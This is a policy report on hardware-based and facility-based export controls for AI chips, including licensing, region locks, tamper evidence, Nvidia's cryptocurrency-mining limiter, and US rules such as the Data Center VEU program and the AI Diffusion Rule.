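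The chip needs outside help to establish its location. In the simplest arrangement, the issuer would renew a license only after the chip had passed a timed location check, which makes region locking a form of offline licensing with an extra condition. The chip could also time a landmark server's replies itself, but an owner who slowed the chip's clock would make the landmark seem closer than it was.

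With a region lock, a smuggler can no longer evade the controls by keeping a chip silent, because a silent chip eventually stops working. The lock also makes network trouble much more harmful to honest owners. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location when slow replies can't rule that out. In a system that only reports, that assumption leads to an inquiry, but with a region lock it could shut down a lawful data center. An attack that disabled the landmarks could eventually stop every chip that depended on them.

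Longer licenses would reduce this danger but weaken the lock. A chip with a month-long license would keep working through a day's outage, but a smuggler who moved it the day after its check might be able to use it for almost a month. The earlier text of the Chip Security Act avoided the problem by barring both kill switches and geofencing.

### Firmware compared with circuits

Petrie proposes introducing firmware licensing first and hardware licensing later. Both could use the same kind of license and approval process, so the regulator would not have to create a new system for the hardware version.

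| | License check in firmware | Security blocks in the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Software development and testing, with no new hardware | Under 1% of the transistors, plus a more complicated chip design |
| Lead time | Three months for a proof of concept and about a year to deployment, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | Two to four years before new chips have a hardware version |
| Chips already sold | Covered if the owner installs the update | Not covered |
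| Strength | One flaw in signed firmware can unlock every chip that still accepts that version | An attacker must alter thousands of circuits on each chip |

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) similarly estimates that hardened hardware would take leading companies 18 months to four years to develop. Ansari adds four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If chip makers started at the beginning of 2027, the hardware version would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. Only the firmware version could help much before then, but it is weaker. How well either version survives a laboratory attack depends on the chip's tamper resistance.

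### How long a license lasts and who can renew it

What happens when a chip loses power partly determines how much a license restrains the chip's next holder. In the security-block design, every allowance returns to zero, so a thief who unplugs a chip needs a new license before the chip will compute anything. Petrie's firmware also discards the unused part of a license when the chip is switched off, but any spare licenses still work. Because each license names a chip and not an owner, a seller could hand over spare ones with the hardware. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more.

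A thief therefore gains little from even a long license in the security-block design, provided the chip loses power during the theft. The license's length matters more when the chip keeps running, as it might after a host state seizes a data center. Short licenses limit how long such a chip can be misused, but they require more frequent renewals and leave less time to repair a broken connection. Honest operators also lose their allowance when they have to switch servers off to replace faulty parts.

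CNAS would let either the chip maker or a regulator renew licenses. Petrie prefers a regulator, because fear of bad publicity might keep a chip maker from refusing customers. The chip maker could still distribute licenses that the regulator had signed. But in the firmware version, the chip maker keeps much of the power because it signs the firmware and could release a version without the license check. Wiring the regulator's public key into the circuits removes that option.

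Requiring several parties to sign a license would limit what any one of them could do. If a license needs two signatures out of three, a thief must steal two keys, and the chips keep running when one signer is absent. If it needs all three, a thief must steal three keys, but any signer can stop the chips by not signing. Governments might want this arrangement for a treaty. The nearest mechanism in Ansari's taxonomy requires several parties to approve a training run. It has no prototype, and its designers haven't decided what happens when a signer doesn't respond.

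If the issuer disappears, the chips stop working. Petrie intended this, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. A chip that unlocked itself after losing contact would be useless as a control, since its owner could cut the connection on purpose. Ansari describes a milder proposal from the think tank RAND, in which an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance, enough for simple tests but too little for serious AI work.

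A lawful second owner also depends on the issuer to renew the chip's license. The chip checks an ID, a number and a signature, which can't distinguish a legal buyer from a thief. Petrie's license application could ask for the owner's identity, location and intended use, so the regulator could approve a new owner after a sale, but this would require a reliable way to record transfers. The issuer would also have an effective veto over the secondhand market, because few people would buy a used chip without knowing they could renew its license.

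### What exists today

Commercial licensing systems, built to collect fees, already slow or disable hardware features. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes one for virtual workstations, which let several users share a graphics chip. An unlicensed workstation starts at full capability, slows down after 20 minutes, and after 24 hours can no longer run CUDA, the Nvidia software that AI programs commonly use to run on its chips. Software on the server enforces these limits, so they are much weaker than a check in the chip.

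Ansari, like O'Gara and colleagues, cites Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to unlock functions already in their server processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documentation from its website, which makes the precedent less encouraging. Critics had complained that customers were paying twice for the same hardware. The technology worked, but buyers may resist a chip that someone else can keep partly locked, even when the reason is only commercial.

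Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates mechanisms on a four-point scale. The top rating is "currently deployable", and no mechanism in the table below reaches it. "Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Stopping mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| License renewal built on existing commercial attestation | Near-term |
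| License renewal that resists a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches embedded in hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling, including region locking | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

Petrie's one-year estimate is consistent with these ratings because it covers a minimal firmware version that leaves some risk of physical attack. A version that could withstand a hostile state is a much larger project.

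Proposals for international agreements already assume that such tools will be available. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Four include kill switches, three include firmware-based offline licensing, and six rely on at least one of the two.

Two newer projects address parts of the problem, although neither was meant for export controls. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate between a processor and an AI accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A separate authority encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number. The gate starts the accelerator only after checking the whole job and confirming that its number is newer than the last. In tests on a small board running a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered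 or sent a second time. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

This working system is evidence that hardware can block unapproved and reused instructions with little loss of speed. But El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope. Resetting the device erases both the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so someone trustworthy has to control the reset, and a smuggler who had the chip would control it. Petrie's fuses are meant to solve this problem, because a burned fuse stays burned after a reset.

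*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to slow a chip without stopping it. The design restricts the chip's fast internal memory, and in simulations of Nvidia's older A100 chip it cut performance by up to 80%. Shrinking one shared memory sharply slowed the stage in which a language model reads its prompt but barely affected the stage in which it writes an answer. Making the same memory respond more slowly mainly slowed the writing stage, so a useful throttle would need both controls. They need fewer than about 10,000 added flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) and take effect in well under a millisecond.

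An 80% cut still leaves a fifth of the chip's performance, which someone with enough smuggled chips might accept. The design is better suited to what Ma and colleagues intended, slowing an AI system whose behavior looks dangerous while people investigate. They assume that a separate mechanism sends the command to throttle, and nobody has yet built their design into a physical chip.

### Accidental shutdown and stolen keys

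The features that stop a smuggler from using a chip could also stop a hospital, a university or a cloud company that had done nothing wrong. A broken connection is the easiest case to handle. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. That should be enough for most network failures, but is less likely to be enough for a long dispute between the issuer's government and the host state.

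Faulty security blocks are a harder problem. Petrie replies that chip companies already know how to test the many ready-made circuit blocks they use. That is a good answer for random manufacturing defects, since the blocks would add less than 1% to the chip. A design mistake is more serious because it would be present in every chip of that generation. The paper recommends mixing several block designs so that an attacker can't defeat them all with one method, but this increases the risk to honest users, because any one design that wrongly blocks its piece of logic can make the whole chip unusable.

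An attacker might also try to shut down chips by destroying the issuer's signing keys. The paper's remedy is to keep encrypted backups of the keys in several places. Even if that failed, the chips would be locked but physically intact. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes an optional response to physical tampering that permanently disables a chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The tamper system is separate from the processor that enforces the rules, so nobody can trigger the destruction remotely. That separation would limit the damage from a hacked licensing system, though a data center full of locked chips would still be an emergency.

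Someone who stole a signing key could write unlimited licenses that every chip would accept. In the firmware version, the chip maker could respond with an update containing a new public key, but people using forged licenses would not install it. In the security-block version, the old public key is part of the circuit and nobody can replace it, so the thief could keep licensing the affected chips for as long as they work. Using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the loss to that batch. The designers would also keep the keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key.

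Backups protect against losing a key but make theft more likely, since each copy must be guarded. Requiring two signatures out of three reduces both risks, because the system survives the loss of any one key and a thief gains nothing by stealing only one. Petrie recommends multiple signers for both designs. This is the strongest of the defenses against key theft, but the signers must be independent enough that no single break-in or government can compromise two of them.

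## How chip controls hold up when the owner is hostile

A control built into a chip can end up in the hands of the people its designers wanted to restrain. A hostile owner, perhaps with a laboratory, can spend months trying to defeat it, ruin several chips in the process, and buy more to practice on. An intruder in a guarded data center has only minutes and may be noticed. The chip maker doesn't see the owner's attempts and usually can't force the owner to install a repair.

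Chip makers didn't design today's protections to resist a hostile owner. Ansari notes that the H100's security features protect cloud customers who share hardware, but don't defend the chip's own operation against physical attack. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies rarely account for a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

### Three levels of adversary

Ansari sorts attackers by their resources. The lowest level consists of companies that want to avoid license fees or reporting duties. They would mostly look for mistakes in firmware and license checks, or disguise one kind of computing as another. Secure Boot and signed firmware should stop most attempts to change the chip's code, if the chip maker implements them well. A company could also lose its business if caught, and a physical attack on thousands of chips would require many employees to keep quiet.

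The middle level is a well-funded group outside government, such as a criminal organization, in a country that leaves it alone. It can buy equipment that measures or disturbs a chip's circuits, so Ansari expects it to be able to physically attack selected chips. The small security blocks in the off-switch design would be more exposed to this group than a single processor in a sealed enclosure, where designers can concentrate their defenses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* plans for an unusually rich group at this level, a secret project with $1 billion to spend. The design aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so it could still succeed if attackers defeated the controls on a few chips.

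A state could probably defeat the protection on any one chip it chose, because it has access to the laboratories that the semiconductor industry uses to find defects, where specialists can examine and alter individual circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to repeat that work on thousands of chips. Ansari worries more that a state could slip in a hidden weakness during design, manufacturing or packaging, which would affect every chip in the production run. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes.

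These levels are not fixed. A company that smuggles chips with its government's approval may be able to borrow the government's laboratory.

### One chip or a hundred thousand

A single unlocked chip is of little use to someone who wants to train a large AI model, which takes thousands. The cost of unlocking many chips has two parts:

cost per chip = one-time cost of finding a method ÷ number of chips + cost of the work on each chip

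If a $1 billion project unlocked 10,000 chips, the one-time cost alone would be $100,000 per chip, well above the price of a new H100. At 100,000 chips, it would fall to $10,000. The work needed on each chip doesn't fall with volume in the same way. If every chip needed a day on a specialized machine, 100,000 chips would occupy one machine for 274 years, or 274 machines for a year. For an attack on software or firmware, though, the work on each chip costs almost nothing.

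This is why each chip should have its own key. If all chips shared one secret, an attacker who read it from a single chip could impersonate or unlock every other chip. With separate keys, the attacker has to repeat the extraction for each chip, and a verifier who discovers the theft can stop trusting that one key. But separate keys don't help against a weakness that all the chips share:

| What the attacker has | How many chips it affects |
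|---|---|
| One chip's own key | That chip |
| A secret shared by a batch | The batch |
| A flaw in signed firmware | Every chip that accepts that version |
| A hidden weakness from the factory | Every chip in the production run |

Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation secrets from server hardware, so designers shouldn't assume that a stored key will stay secret. Tee and Happel propose a fingerprinting method that doesn't rely on a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A method for 100,000 chips would have to tell apart many more near-identical devices.

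The number of chips matters less when the attacker wants information. One compromised chip could be enough to steal an AI model that passes through it. So a protection strong enough to keep smuggled chips from being useful may still be too weak to guard secrets.

### Resisting tampering and revealing it

A tamper-resistant chip is hard to alter. A tamper-evident chip may be easier to alter, but the change leaves a trace that an inspector can find. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a further option, a tamper-responsive chip, which erases its secrets or permanently destroys itself when attacked.

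Some enclosures can make secrets unreadable when broken open, without a battery or an alarm. O'Gara and colleagues describe one based on a physical unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny irregularities in a material that nobody can reproduce. The key encrypts information inside the enclosure. Breaking the enclosure changes the irregularities, so the device can no longer recreate the key or read the information. O'Gara and colleagues caution that protecting the chip alone can leave weak points where it connects to its memory and other components.

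Enclosures also complicate cooling and repairs in a data center. A recent Nvidia chip can give off more than a kilowatt of heat, which has to escape through or around the protective layer. Every authorized opening for repairs gives someone a chance to tamper. A larger enclosure is easier to fit around existing equipment, but it contains more parts that can fail, and an attacker who opens it reaches many chips at once. *Open Problems* lists the conflict between tamper protection and the practical needs of AI hardware as unsolved.

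Ansari argues that governments shouldn't wait for a chip nobody can break. Against companies and criminal groups, protection has to make cheating cost more than complying. Against states, it has to make tampering leave evidence. Ansari's model is nuclear safeguards, in which a state can break a seal but can't easily hide the break. CNAS also considers tamper evidence a promising next step and more feasible than full tamper-proofing.

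The argument is strongest for large-scale tampering. Suppose an inspector examines 300 chips chosen at random from 100,000 and always recognizes an altered one. If the owner has altered 1% of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

If the owner has altered only ten chips, the chance of detection falls to about 3%. Inspectors would therefore probably miss a small experiment but catch an attempt to unlock enough chips for a large training run.

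However, this calculation assumes that the inspector can choose from all the chips. An owner could report the altered ones as lost or broken and move them elsewhere, so the inspector also needs a reliable register. Some checks involve cutting a chip open, so the owner must agree to lose it. A smuggled chip may also be kept in a building that nobody from the supplier state can enter, so inspectors would never see its broken seal.

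Tamper evidence therefore makes a control that travels with the chip depend partly on the facility, because the operator has to open the racks and the host state has to admit the inspectors. CNAS accepts this dependence. It calls tamper evidence potentially sufficient where occasional inspections are possible, and wants later chips to be tamper-proof enough to need fewer visits. The lower standard is reasonable for chips that a state has declared and agreed to show, but it is much less useful for chips that have disappeared.

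Remote attestation could replace some visits. *Open Problems* describes enclosures whose physical irregularities let a device prove remotely that nobody has tampered with it. A missing proof could mean that the enclosure is broken or just that the device is switched off. If the chip also needed the proof to renew its usage license, a chip that couldn't provide it would eventually stop working without anyone visiting. The license check would then need tamper resistance too, because the owner could attack it instead.

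Tamper evidence has little effect on an owner who doesn't care about being caught. CNAS distinguishes between covertly and openly adversarial settings. A company hiding a violation has reason to fear that a broken seal will expose it, but once a state has publicly abandoned an agreement, only tamper resistance can slow its use of the chips.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what customers do with chips they own. In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of its graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant performing huge numbers of calculations in return for payment. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut its hash rate, the number of calculations per second, by about 50%.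 Nvidia offered miners a separate line of products.

The RTX 3060's mining limit depended on the driver, the software that lets a computer use the card. Within three weeks of the card's launch on February 25, Nvidia itself released a driver without the complete limiter. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the card accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver but couldn't recall the copies already downloaded, which had no expiry date. The damage was partial because some checks still worked and the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Smith estimated that an unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day, so miners had a good reason to keep a copy.

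Nvidia strengthened the limit in May, when it began selling revised RTX 3060 cards and extended the restriction to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Smith reports in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (2021) that the new cards' firmware required a minimum driver version, which kept owners from using older drivers that lacked the limiter. Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change didn't apply to cards people had already bought.

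The stronger version of Nvidia's mining limiter held for about a year, though miners found partial workarounds sooner. On May 7, 2022, the mining software company NiceHash announced it could fully unlock some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the full bypass worked on the RTX 3080 Ti. Less than two weeks later, NiceHash had removed 90% of the restriction in a newer version of the limiter, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

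Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining on September 15, 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limiter about a month later. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a similar currency and found that its hash rate rose from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes per second with the new driver.

The limiter was therefore at least partly effective for most of the roughly 16 months between its strengthening and the end of Ethereum mining. It worked better than its reputation suggests, but the attackers were miners and a software company, without the help of a state laboratory. Once NiceHash had a method, its customers only had to download it. A control on AI chips that relied on similar software would face richer attackers and probably have to last longer. The case is weaker evidence against a control built into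 the chip's circuits, because an attacker may have to work on every chip separately.

### What an imperfect control is worth

A control that someone will eventually defeat can still be useful. It makes smuggled chips more expensive, delays their use, and forces the buyer to find specialists who might fail or reveal the smuggling. Ansari's test of whether cheating costs more than complying works well for a company that could buy chips legally. A buyer under an export ban can't, so it will compare the cost of unlocking a smuggled chip with that of renting chips abroad or buying weaker ones at home. If those alternatives are good enough, a control that adds only a moderate amount to the price of a smuggled chip can still discourage smuggling.

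The holder of an altered chip may also lose updates and support. New firmware could restore the control, so the holder might have to keep an old version with known faults, and could hardly send the chip back to its maker for repair. These losses would hurt a cloud company that depends on reliable service, but a smuggler's customer has probably given up official support already. The mining limiter shows why it is risky to rely on this penalty. NiceHash recommended a recent Nvidia driver for its unlocking software, so its users didn't have to choose between updates and unrestricted mining.

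Chip makers can also learn from attacks and improve the next generation. Nvidia needed less than three months to ship graphics cards with stronger firmware, though a change to an AI chip's circuits would take years. Older chips would keep their weaknesses but become less valuable as faster ones replaced them. The security module that CNAS proposes would also force users to install fixes for firmware or software flaws, which would help with chips already sold as long as the module itself remained intact.

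The benefit is clearest when a supplier state adds the control to its existing export rules. If the control fails, the state loses one layer of protection. The risk is greater if the state relies on the control to allow more exports, because it can't recall the chips after an attacker succeeds. CNAS wants secure chips to make narrower export restrictions possible, but it would introduce them in stages. The Commerce Department would base export permission on a chip's security features and destination, while the US cybersecurity agency would run tests and pay outsiders to find flaws. CNAS suggests starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the AI chips already on sale.

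## Controls that depend on the data center, its operator and its host state

Nobody yet sells an AI chip that stops working when its owner breaks an export rule. A supplier state that allows chip exports therefore relies mostly on facility-bound controls, which depend on the operator, its guards and the host state. These controls are less sophisticated than a signed usage license, but they are in force now and can cover chips that left the factory years ago.

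### From the license to the next shipment

Suppose an operator in Malaysia wants 10,000 chips. The export license names the operator, the building and the permitted use. The operator accepts conditions, such as refusing customers on a US blacklist, and uses guards and account software to enforce them. Inspectors visit, or the operator submits reports. If the operator violates the conditions, the supplier state refuses it more chips.

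Each step depends on somebody who could fail or refuse to carry it out:

| Step | Who carries it out | Who can break it |
|---|---|---|
| A license names a site and a user | The exporter and BIS | A buyer who lies about either one |
| The operator accepts conditions | The operator's managers | The same managers, or a new owner who never agreed |
| Guards and software apply the conditions | The operator's staff | A bribed employee, an intruder, or a customer with false papers |
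| Inspectors check | US officials or hired auditors | A host state that refuses entry, or an operator that hides things before the visit |
| The supplier state refuses future chips | BIS | A buyer who needs no more US chips, or the supplier state itself if it prefers the sale |

The other steps are effective mostly because of the last one. A buyer has little reason to keep a promise about a data center in another country except that it wants to keep buying chips. That reason is strong for a cloud company that has to replace its chips every few years, but weak for a shell company that plans to disappear after one large purchase.

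Exporters can do some checks before they ship chips. In May 2025 BIS gave them a list of 11 red flags and seven precautions, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks. One red flag is a delivery address in a residential area, and one precaution is to examine the buyer's data center. The data center check is hard to fool when the order is large. Ten thousand recent chips at more than a kilowatt each need over 10 megawatts, before cooling, so a buyer whose building has a 2-megawatt connection must be planning to put most of them somewhere else.

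### The reach of the law and the reach of enforcement

US export law still applies after a chip clears customs. BIS can require a license to export a chip from the United States, to reexport it from one foreign country to another, or to make an in-country transfer, which changes the chip's user or use within a foreign country. Its foreign direct product rule also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan.

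BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access requires a license for certain changes in how a data center uses its chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that this requirement applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale.

US export controls can also depend on who owns the recipient. Since November 17, 2023, advanced chips have needed a license if they are going to a subsidiary of a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the subsidiary is located. BIS repeated this on May 31, 2026, because companies had become unsure whether the requirement was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

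The legal obligation therefore travels with the chip, as a key inside it would, but the means of enforcing it do not. BIS's guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips is an extreme example. According to Kharon, BIS thinks Huawei probably had the chips made with US technology and without permission, so it warned that even storing or servicing one is presumptively illegal. A bank in Frankfurt will take that warning seriously, but a Shenzhen data center that runs on Ascend chips can ignore it if it buys nothing from the US and has no staff there.

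Enforcement needs a person, an asset or a business relationship within US reach. An American cloud company has all of these. A Malaysian operator may have a dollar bank account, executives who travel to California and a standing order for spare parts. A broker working through a shell company may have nothing that the United States can seize or withhold. BIS can add the shell company to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a license to receive US goods, but the broker can register another company.

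The host state can fill this gap by sending its own police and prosecutors, if the operator has broken a local law and the government wants to act. The Bureau of Industry and Security is trying to give governments a reason to act. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. This shifts the threat from a broker who has little to lose to a government that trades with the United States every day. The restrictions could also hurt honest companies in that country because of the broker's offense.

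### The Data Center Validated End User program

The most complete US attempt to build controls around a facility is the Data Center Validated End User program, which took effect on October 2, 2024. Once BIS has examined and approved a buyer as a validated end user (VEU), suppliers can ship it eligible chips without a license for each sale. The program was open to data centers in countries to which exports of advanced chips required a license, except those under a US arms embargo.

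The application was demanding. According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an applicant had to supply:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it
- any business ties with organizations on US blacklists
- the physical and electronic security at each site, and the rules for employee access
- plans for cybersecurity, staff vetting, activity logs and incident reports
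- an account of how much computing each intended use would need
- the design of its network and the companies that supplied its equipment and services

The applicant's national government also had to take part. BIS would consider whether the host state had given the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology, so a company had little chance of approval if its government would not deal with the Commerce and State Departments. This requirement sensibly addresses the weakest part of the arrangement by asking the host state to commit itself before the chips arrive, while the United States can still withhold them. However, the assurance is only a promise, and a later government may not keep it.

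Approval would come with conditions based on the risk. BIS's examples included barring anyone who works for a blacklisted organization and limiting how much computing power the operator could provide to countries of concern. The operator had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, who would check for missing or misused chips. Twice a year, it had to report its inventory, the arrival date and recipient of each delivery, its use of computing power, and its customers.

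Those reports would have given BIS information about users, which no location check can provide. But if chips left the building the day after one report, the next would not be due for about six months, and a dishonest operator would leave the loss out of it. Only a visit or a signed reply from the chips would then reveal the loss.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, an approval covers specific data centers. The operator may move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and it needs separate permission to send them to a third party abroad.

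A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments decides who gets this status. It must vote unanimously to approve a company but needs only a majority to remove one, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a reprint of the committee's procedures.

A data center can lose its status under the program. Under the older, general version, the committee removed three chip plants in China belonging to Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The plants lost their standing permission to receive US goods but kept the equipment they had already installed. A data center removed from the program would likewise receive no new chips under it but could keep running all the chips it already had.

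The data center version may never have had a member. BIS had publicly named none when the rule took effect, according to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), and there is no clear public record of a later approval. The program's present status is also unclear. BIS rewrote the program three months after creating it, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has since withdrawn. Because an earlier rule created the original program, withdrawing the Diffusion Rule doesn't necessarily abolish it. But BIS's summary of the withdrawal doesn't mention the program, so an operator would be unwise to plan a site around it without asking BIS.

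### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, extended the idea of the approved data center worldwide. It was published on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to anyone in any country, with exceptions for lower-risk cases. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has a copy of the model.

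BIS reasoned that every export raises the risk of theft or diversion, even one to a trustworthy buyer in an allied country. But it accepted that foreign companies need large numbers of chips for other countries to benefit from AI. It therefore decided to judge each application by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security the recipient agreed to provide. The largest clusters would be in low-risk countries, and the best American models would go abroad only to well-protected sites.

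Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the two classes of validated end user (VEU) that the rule created for companies that wanted to build many data centers. A universal VEU, from the United States or certain allied countries, could build almost anywhere on a single authorization. A national VEU could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but its authorization covered only specified locations. Giving so much weight to a company's home country makes sense if enforcement depends on reaching the company, though a well-run operator in India or Brazil could reasonably ask why its nationality should matter more than its security.

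Applicants of both kinds had to meet published guidelines. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that they needed a track record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards at large data centers, or at least a credible plan to meet them. They also had to show that they would obey US export law and respect human rights. BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for three of the guidelines.

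On May 13, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, so the deadline never took effect. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, companies with data center projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India had lobbied for this because the rule limited how much computing power those countries could have and what the sites could do with it.

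The text stayed in the federal code because a press release doesn't repeal a regulation. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies deciding for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule. BIS guidance in May 2026 then set limits on the promise not to enforce. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the promise never covered shipments to China, to other arms-embargoed countries or to companies headquartered there.

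BIS formally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, 22 months after publishing it, and said it had never enforced it. The same document imposed the new license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. That brought two of the countries whose projects had featured in the lobbying back under control, but not India. No operator ever had to meet the security conditions, so the episode is poor evidence about whether they would have worked, but it does show how quickly a control that exists only in regulations can be removed.

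### Chip sales to China under the January 2026 rule

In January 2026 BIS applied facility conditions to sales of advanced chips to China, where such conditions are much harder to apply. It had previously presumed that it would refuse applications for these sales, but according to the Federal Register (2026), it would now consider some of them case by case.

The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

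990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

That is well under the limit. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names as an example, comes to about 20,900 and only just fits.

Several conditions apply before a chip leaves the United States. Total shipments of a chip model, such as the H200, to China and Macau can't exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says.

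After delivery, control passes largely to the buyer. The exporter certifies that the buyer will screen its customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The application must describe the site's security measures and list remote users who are in, or whose parent company is headquartered in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. These promises covered remote use that the law itself did not. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

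BIS requires the testing laboratory to have no financial interest in any party to the sale, but it leaves the screening of users to the buyer, which earns money from them. In explaining the rule, BIS gives no outsider a comparable role inside the Chinese data center and describes no visits there. The buyer may also have to turn away a Chinese military contractor because the U.S. government wants it to, even though the Chinese government may want the opposite.

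BIS could try to check the screening in several ways. It could ask for updated customer lists and compare them with the application, which would catch careless operators but not dishonest ones. It could compare the site's electricity use with its declared business. If the building draws enough power for 8,000 busy chips and the named customers account for only 5,000, the operator should explain the difference. Investigators could also pose as a forbidden customer and try to rent chips. This needs no permission from Beijing, but it tests only services open to strangers, so it would miss a contractor with a private arrangement.

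An inspector with access to the accounts and the machines could learn more, but China would have to agree to the visit. Chinese law also restricts companies from handing data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval, so even a willing buyer might be unable to share its records. Attestation wouldn't solve this because it doesn't identify the customer. Compliance with the condition therefore depends mainly on the buyer's hope of getting another license. That hope is an incentive while H200s are better than what the buyer can get in China, but it will weaken as Chinese chips improve.

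U.S. rules control resale within China more tightly than the first sale. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse an in-country transfer. But if a Chinese data center sold its H200s to another company in China without a license, American officials could not enforce the rule there.

### American operators in the Gulf

For large projects in the Persian Gulf, the United States has used an arrangement in which American companies run some of the sites. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and the Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centers and offer cloud services from them. The companies involved in the first large installation, a 1-gigawatt cluster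 called Stargate UAE, announced that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

The operator's nationality matters because a government may be unable to enforce its laws against a foreign company. Oracle has its headquarters, revenue and executives in the United States, so US authorities can fine the company or prosecute its managers. BIS applied the same reasoning in its November 2026 rule, which exempts shipments to US-headquartered companies from the new license requirement for the five countries if the exporter reports them.

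Some Gulf chips go to operators that aren't American. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It said both must meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but its announcement didn't specify them, so outsiders can't judge how strict the terms are or whether the companies are complying. BIS has more influence over these two buyers than over a broker, because both need many more chips for their plans.

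An American operator is a good safeguard against a dishonest customer or a careless employee. It is less useful in a dispute with the host state, which can cut off the power or order the operator's staff to leave.

### How many inspectors there are

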